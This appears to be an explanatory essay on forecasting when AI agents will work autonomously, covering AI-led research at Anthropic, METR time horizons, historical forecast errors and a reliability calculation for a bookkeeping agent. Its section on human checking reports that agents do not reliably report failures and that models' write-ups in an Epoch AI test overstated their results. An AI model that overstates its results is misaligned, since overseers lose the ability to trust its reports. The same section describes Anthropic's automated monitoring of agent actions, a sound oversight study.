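| Measure | Result | Who chose the approach | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's code that Claude wrote, September 2026 | Over 90% | Mostly engineers | Engineers |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude led, August 2026 | 26% | Claude, from general instructions | Claude rated how much of the work was its own |
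| Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method | 15% of the human method's gain for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2% for Claude Fable 5 | The agents | Epoch AI measured the gain |
| Two unpublished research questions | No acceptable result | The agents | The researchers whose questions they were |

The first row counts code, which is a poor measure of research. According to the same securities filing, each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view, considers the case where the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck. If engineers used to spend half their time on code and half on other work, such as deciding what to test, and every piece of code still needs its share of the other work, then even instant coding could only double their output. A 45-fold increase therefore means either that agents have sped up the other work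 too or that much of the new code is worth less than the old. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, expected the new code to be worth less. It guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing 90% of their code, because agents make it easy to produce code of very little value.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude leads 26% of the company's internal AI research and development work, up from below 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into several hundred types. Claude investigated how staff did each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated that type on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from general instructions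 while people supervise. None of the work reached full autonomy. A model's ratings of its own importance need some outside check, and even accurate ratings would describe tasks within projects that people chose.

The other two tests removed that help. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments and got the poor results in the table. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about invention. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) gave agents two questions that researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

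Agents now do much of the building, but people still make most of the decisions about what to do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes a similar division between engineering and research. At OpenAI, high-level planning accounts for only a tiny share of what agents write. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found the same pattern inside four AI companies in the spring. Agents finished software projects of days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but were much weaker when the work needed strategic judgement.

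The product rule shows how large this difference can be. A project might have four stages: choosing an idea, building the software, running the experiment and interpreting the result. Suppose an agent succeeds at the two middle stages 99% and 95% of the time, but chooses a good idea only 30% of the time and interprets the result correctly only 40% of the time. Alone, it succeeds on 11% of projects. If a person does the first and last stages instead, and gets each right 90% of the time, the pair succeeds on 76%. The agent does most of the labour in both cases. With success rates like these, agents could greatly speed up a company's research, as METR thinks has happened at Anthropic, but produce little worth publishing on their own.

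### How much people still check

Someone has to read what agents produce, partly because agents don't reliably report their failures. In Epoch AI's test, the models' write-ups overstated their results. But agents now produce far more than people can read closely. At 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, an OpenAI researcher who only reviewed their work would have about 19 minutes to review each hour of it.

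Nobody has published a good count of how often people check an agent's finished work before using it. OpenAI's data on interventions comes closest, but it measures help during a task. Anthropic's ratings give a rough idea of how closely people are involved. Claude is at least a collaborator in over 90% of the company's AI research and development, including the 26% that it leads, so people still do a substantial part of the work in roughly two-thirds of cases.

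Anthropic has better figures on its monitoring for dangerous behaviour, where software does nearly all the checking. In August 2026 its agents made more than a billion decisions. One automatic system examines actions before they happen and blocked about one in 47,000. Another examines records of finished work and flags about 100,000 a week for review. People read the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000 of those flagged.

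## Forecasting agents from the earlier record

Translation, driverless cars and household robots all took far longer than their makers forecast, but these cases may overstate the chance that AI agents will be late too, because people remember them partly for their lateness. Long delays lead to inquiries, critical essays and embarrassing quotations, while machines that arrive on time get little comment. Suppose half of all such machines arrive badly late, and historians write about three-quarters of the late ones but only a tenth of the others. Then 88% of the histories are about late machines, and anyone who treats them as a fair sample will put the next machine's chance of being late at 88% instead of 50%.

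### Machines that came early

In 2014 Wired asked Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best programs for the board game Go, when a computer would beat a top player without a head start. He guessed ten years. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

AI also improved at mathematics faster than people expected. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley had forecasters predict scores on a set of competition problems, when the best model solved about 7% of them. The forecasters expected models to solve half by 2025, and one did within a year. In late 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median forecast was a 50% chance that within 27 years AI could solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics.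 Three years later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided part of the approach, so Claude did not work entirely on its own, but few people had expected even this much so soon.

Go and mathematical proof have three advantages over driving. A computer can check the result, since the rules of Go determine the winner and a program can verify every step of a proof written in Lean, the language of the Riemann proof. Trying again is easy, and AlphaGo learned from millions of games against itself. A lost game or a wrong proof also hurts nobody.

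These advantages don't guarantee fast progress. Chess has all three, yet Herbert Simon's 1957 forecast of a computer champion was thirty years too early. Simon also predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years. Machine proofs came much later than that, though much earlier than the 2023 forecast. The advantages probably matter most once researchers have a method that learns from its own attempts, because it can then make millions of attempts.

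A project can also finish on time without these advantages. Apollo reached the moon by President Kennedy's deadline even though each flight was expensive and a failure could kill the crew. It had an enormous budget and a crew who could take control, as Neil Armstrong did when he steered the lander past a field of boulders.

### Learning from similar projects

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls working with a team on a school textbook about decision-making. Everyone estimated that the book would take one and a half to two and a half years to finish. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and none of the others had taken less than seven years. The expert had known this but had not used it in his estimate. The team took eight more years to finish the book.

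Kahneman and Amos Tversky called an estimate built from a project's own details the inside view, and one based on the results of similar projects the outside view. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a reference class of similar past projects, lists how far each one missed its forecast, and uses those errors to correct the new forecast.

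Half of the rail projects in Flyvbjerg's data went over budget by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), he applied these figures to a tram line in Edinburgh with a basic estimate of £255 million. The city would need £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget, and £400 million for a four-in-five chance.

This works for railways because there are many of them and they resemble one another. The right reference class for AI agents isn't obvious. The table gives seven forecasts about computers. The last column divides the actual wait by the forecast wait, so a number above 1 means the machine arrived later than forecast.

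| Forecast | Forecast wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dostert, 1954: useful machine translation | 3 to 5 years | About 60 years | 12 to 20 |
| Simon, 1957: computer chess champion | 10 years | 40 years | 4 |
| Brin, 2012: driverless rides for ordinary people | 5 years | 8 years | 1.6 |
| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of code | 3 to 6 months | 18 months, at one company | 3 to 6 |
| Coulom, 2014: computer beats a top Go player | 10 years | 2 years | 0.2 |
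| Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021: half of the competition problems | 4 years | Under 1 year | 0.2 |
| AI researchers, 2023: a problem like the Millennium Prize ones | 27 years | 3 years | 0.1 |

Correcting a two-year forecast by these ratios could give anything from about three months to forty years. The seven cases are also hand-picked, so their average ratio would mean nothing. But people promoting a project, a field or a company made the forecasts that proved too optimistic, while people with less to promote made the ones that proved too cautious. Todd found the same division in his comparison of recent forecasts. So it is reasonable to move company leaders' dates later and outside panels' dates earlier, whatever the technology.

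### Always twenty years away

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, draws on 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction, which is soon enough to be interesting but late enough that few people will check.

They also reported that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's. In 2016 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, described an error in the data behind that comparison, so the finding that predictions cluster around twenty years is more secure.

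Armstrong and Sotala attribute the poor record partly to a lack of feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicts AI in twenty years gets no useful feedback for most of a career. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress that requires only more work from progress that requires a new insight, whose timing is much harder to predict. General translation turned out to need new insights.

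Forecasts about agents get feedback much sooner. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she called her forecast much too conservative. By November the horizon was about 40 hours, although METR had changed its tasks by then. A forecaster who misses twice in the same direction can correct for it, but the forecasters in Armstrong and Sotala's collection had little chance to do so.

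### Agents compared with cars, robots and translation

| | Agents doing software and office work | Driverless cars | Robots that handle objects | Machine translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a failure | From a wasted run to a wrong payment or lost data | From a blocked road to a death | From a dropped towel to an injury | From an odd sentence to a misled patient |
| Can it be undone? | Usually, if the agent works on a copy; seldom after it has sent something out | Seldom after a crash | Often after a missed grasp, never after a breakage | Only before someone acts on it |
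| Ease of checking | Easy if the work has good tests, hard if it needs judgement | Hard, because serious failures are so rare | Easy for one grasp, harder for a tidy room | Hard for anyone who reads only one of the languages |
| Freedom to restrict the domain | Large | Large, down to chosen streets and weather | Large in warehouses, small in homes | Large, as with weather bulletins |
| Separate parts or one general model | One general model with tools | Separate parts, which some companies have merged | Separate parts, now giving way to one model | Separate parts until one network replaced them |
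| Rate of improvement | Horizon doubles every 3.6 months on checkable tasks | Length of drive without a takeover doubles every 20 months, for Tesla | No common measure | Slow for decades, then fast from the mid-2010s |

An agent that repairs code in a private copy has most of the advantages of a program that plays Go. If the same agent pays suppliers or writes to customers, it is closer to a driverless car, because it can't take back what it has sent. A single forecast for "agents" therefore makes little sense, even when they use the same model.

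The agents' advantages also have limits. Retries cost less than crashes, but Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents. The fast improvement has been mostly on software tasks. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes.

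### Reasons to expect a long delay

Andrej Karpathy's rule is that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. By that rule, an agent that does 90% of its jobs correctly is only a third of the way to 99.9%. He expects agents to need about a decade to match an employee.

Brooks gives two other reasons for caution in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017). One is that people confuse performance with competence. Someone who can describe a photograph of people playing frisbee can also say roughly how far a frisbee flies and whether a person can eat one, so observers assume the same of a machine that describes the photograph. The other is that exponential growth stops. The memory of a $400 iPod roughly doubled each year to reach 160 gigabytes in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the largest iPhone that year had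 256 gigabytes.

The iPod is a weak comparison for agents, since its memory stopped growing when customers had room for all their music, and it's hard to imagine companies having no use for a more reliable agent. METR has seen no slowdown in its time horizons, so it doesn't fit a curve that levels off. Without a slowdown, tiny changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. This is a good reason not to predict a ceiling, though one may still exist.

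The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to change the economy even if models improve quickly. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the work inside them. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a program that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases at a hospital. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its correct predictions only repeated the doctor's diagnosis.

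Programmers have adopted agents much faster than factories adopted electricity. According to the AI Futures Project, sales of Anthropic's coding agent were running at more than $2.5 billion a year by early 2026, about five times the figure Anthropic announced in September 2025. Slow adoption also would not imply slow progress towards autonomy, because a company could build an agent that needs no supervision years before most of its customers trust it.

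### The untidy parts of a job

Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, asked why people still write their own emails if models can do hour-long tasks. A model can write a polite reply in seconds, but the right reply may depend on a conversation in a corridor last week, what the sender is really asking for, and how much the writer wants the job. Benchmarks usually give the model everything it needs, so they leave out the work of gathering this context.

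The choice of tasks can also make a trend misleading. Ho cites a thought experiment by the researcher Tamay Besiroglu, who imagined measuring the horizon with chess. By that measure, computers of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days, although they couldn't do most things that take a person a minute. Some researchers at the time saw chess as a route to general intelligence, and Ho suggests that the present focus on software could be the same mistake.

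A newer test supports Ho's concern. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes giving six models real tasks from Hong's employer, the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. One reason for such gaps, according to Newsroom America, is that much of the progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results and is hard to use when nobody can quickly check the results. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks.

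In the discussion below Ho's essay, Thomas Kwa of METR made a prediction that could settle much of this disagreement. He expects more realistic tasks to be harder for models by a constant factor, but he expects models to improve on them at a similar rate. Even a large constant factor would then mean a fairly short delay. Naam finds METR-style horizons 33 times as long as the horizons OpenAI measures on its own work. If that ratio stays the same, the horizons on OpenAI's work would reach about the current METR-style level after five more doublings (2^5 is 32), which would take about 18 months at the recent pace.

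Naam thinks the ratio is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. If he's right, adding a fixed number of months to a forecast won't correct for the difference. His evidence comes from one company over four months, so another year of such measurements would help more than further argument.

### Reasons to expect a short delay

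The simplest argument for a short delay comes from extending METR's trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025), which introduced the time horizon, projected that agents would reach a horizon of one working month between late 2028 and early 2031. From a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, a working month of 167 hours is about two doublings away. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, agents would reach one working month in mid-2027.

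The AI Futures Model, a computer simulation from the group behind *AI 2027*, also includes the effect of AI on AI research. It estimates how much computing, adjusted for better algorithms, companies need to build an automated coder. The original version based this estimate on METR's horizons and a judgement about how long a horizon an automated coder needs. In the spring of 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the necessary 80% horizon from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date for an automated coder forward by about six months.

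In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that they don't know which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

After METR's November report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The median was February 2027 among simulations that matched METR's estimate of the current speed-up. The group also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all office work before 2028. Several of the methods depend on data about Anthropic, and an error in that data would shift all of their estimates together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

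Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a similar conclusion from METR's report and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck ahead. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that AI research will probably be automated sooner than he had thought. He is less sure what happens afterwards, because companies may run short of computing power for experiments even if they have unlimited AI researchers. He also notes that some of the recent acceleration came from progress becoming easier rather than from AI doing more of the work.

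### One model instead of many parts

Another reason to expect agents sooner is that one general model performs most of their functions. When separate teams build the parts of a machine, the whole has to wait for the slowest team. If an agent depends on ten functions that each work 95% of the time, each function must fail about fifty times less often for the whole to work 99% of the time. If new versions of a general model halve the failures on all ten functions every four months, this takes just under two years.

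Translation supports this argument, since it improved quickly after one network replaced the separate dictionary and grammar stages. In the AXRP interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, who works at METR, makes the related point that if the training methods that improved models at software are general, developers may find it fairly easy to apply them to other work. He accepts the objection that measuring models on software overstates what they can do elsewhere, because developers have concentrated on software.

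Driving is a less encouraging precedent, because Tesla replaced most of its hand-written driving code with a single neural network in 2024 and its cars still improved far more slowly than agents. A general model also improves unevenly. For example, OpenAI's agents pass most checks on training runs but fail most of the complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. If a job needs ten functions, and nine become perfect while the tenth works 90% of the time, the agent still fails one job in ten. Functions that share a model also share its mistakes, so an agent that checks its own work may misread the same invoice twice.

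### A forecasting procedure

A company might want an agent to do a day's bookkeeping, which takes a person eight hours. A forecaster could estimate in six steps when the agent will be ready.

1. List every function, including the connections between them and recovery from mistakes. The agent has to read invoices, match them with orders, query differences, record the amounts and pay. It also has to recognise that "Smith Ltd" on an invoice is "J. Smith Limited" in the accounts, and notice a duplicate payment before it goes out.
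2. Set the reliability that the job requires. Here the company will accept one bad day in a hundred, or 99% success.
3. Measure the agent on whole days of real bookkeeping at that level of reliability. A 50% horizon is a poor substitute.
4. Estimate how fast the agent is improving, preferably on the same kind of work.
5. Add the time it takes to prove that the agent is reliable enough.
6. State who will check, correct or take over from the agent, and how often.

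The company probably can't do the third step properly yet, so it has to work from METR's 50% horizon and an assumption about the hazard rate. If h is the current 50% horizon, t the length of the job and R the required success rate, the number of doublings the horizon still needs is

D = log2(t / h) − (1/κ) × log2(−log2 R)

The Weibull shape κ is 1 if the hazard is constant and below 1 if it falls as the task goes on. For R = 99%, −log2 R is 0.0145, and the base-2 logarithm of that is −6.11. With a 12-hour horizon, log2(8/12) is −0.58. The horizon must therefore double 5.5 times if the hazard is constant and 9.6 times if κ is 0.6.

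The table also shows the result from the newer horizon of about 40 hours. The recent pace is one doubling every 4 months for the first two rows and every 3.6 months for the others. The last column uses the seven-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025.

| Starting horizon | Curve | Doublings | Wait at the recent pace | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, February 2026 | Constant hazard | 5.5 | 22 months | 39 months |
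| 12 hours, February 2026 | Weibull, shape 0.6 | 9.6 | 38 months | 67 months |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | Constant hazard | 3.8 | 14 months | 27 months |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | Weibull, shape 0.6 | 7.9 | 28 months | 55 months |

At the recent pace, the February figures give a date of about December 2027 with a constant hazard and April 2029 with the Weibull curve. The November figures give January 2028 and March 2029, so the newer measurement hardly changes the forecast, while the choice of curve changes it by more than a year. The agent needs a 50% horizon of about 550 hours (14 working weeks) with a constant hazard, and about 9,300 hours (more than four and a half working years) with the Weibull curve. METR has no tasks as long as the Weibull estimate, so nobody can check it directly.

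The required reliability matters just as much. For 90% success on the same eight-hour job, starting from 40 hours, the wait is between one and eight months. Nearly all the remaining time is spent raising the success rate from 90% to 99%.

### Proof, people and what the calculation leaves out

Showing that this agent is reliable takes less time than showing it for a driverless car. By the rule of three, the agent has to complete about 300 days' worth of bookkeeping without a failure to show 99% reliability with 95% confidence. Copies of the agent can work through old records in parallel. If a person takes an hour to check each day's bookkeeping, checking all of it takes them about seven and a half weeks. One failure raises the requirement to about 475 days' worth. Each new model has to be tested again, and old records don't show how the agent would handle a supplier who argues.

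Human review can greatly shorten the wait. If a bookkeeper checks the work before any money leaves and catches nine mistakes in ten, the agent has to reach only 90% for the company to get 99%. The company could then use the agent within one to eight months instead of 14 to 28. That may be the sensible choice, but the company should call it assisted bookkeeping, and its forecast for doing without the reviewer is still 14 to 28 months.

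The calculation assumes that 99% is possible. It isn't if two days in a hundred contain an invoice that only a telephone call can explain and the agent can't make calls. The calculation also treats all failures as equal, although a misspelt street name matters less than a payment to the wrong account. Finally, it assumes that the doubling time stays the same, but a shortage of computing power could lengthen it and AI's contribution to research could shorten it.

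The largest omission is probably the difference between METR's tidy tasks and a real company's accounts. If bookkeeping is 33 times as hard by Naam's comparison, the forecast needs five more doublings. His ratio applies to 80% success on AI research, so this is only a rough guide. At the recent pace, the wait rises from 14–28 months to 32–46 months. At seven months per doubling, it rises to five to seven and a half years, and the longest wait would end not long before Karpathy's decade does. So people who expect agents next year and people who expect them in the 2030s could be using the same formula with different values for the shape of the curve, the doubling time and the gap between tests and real work.
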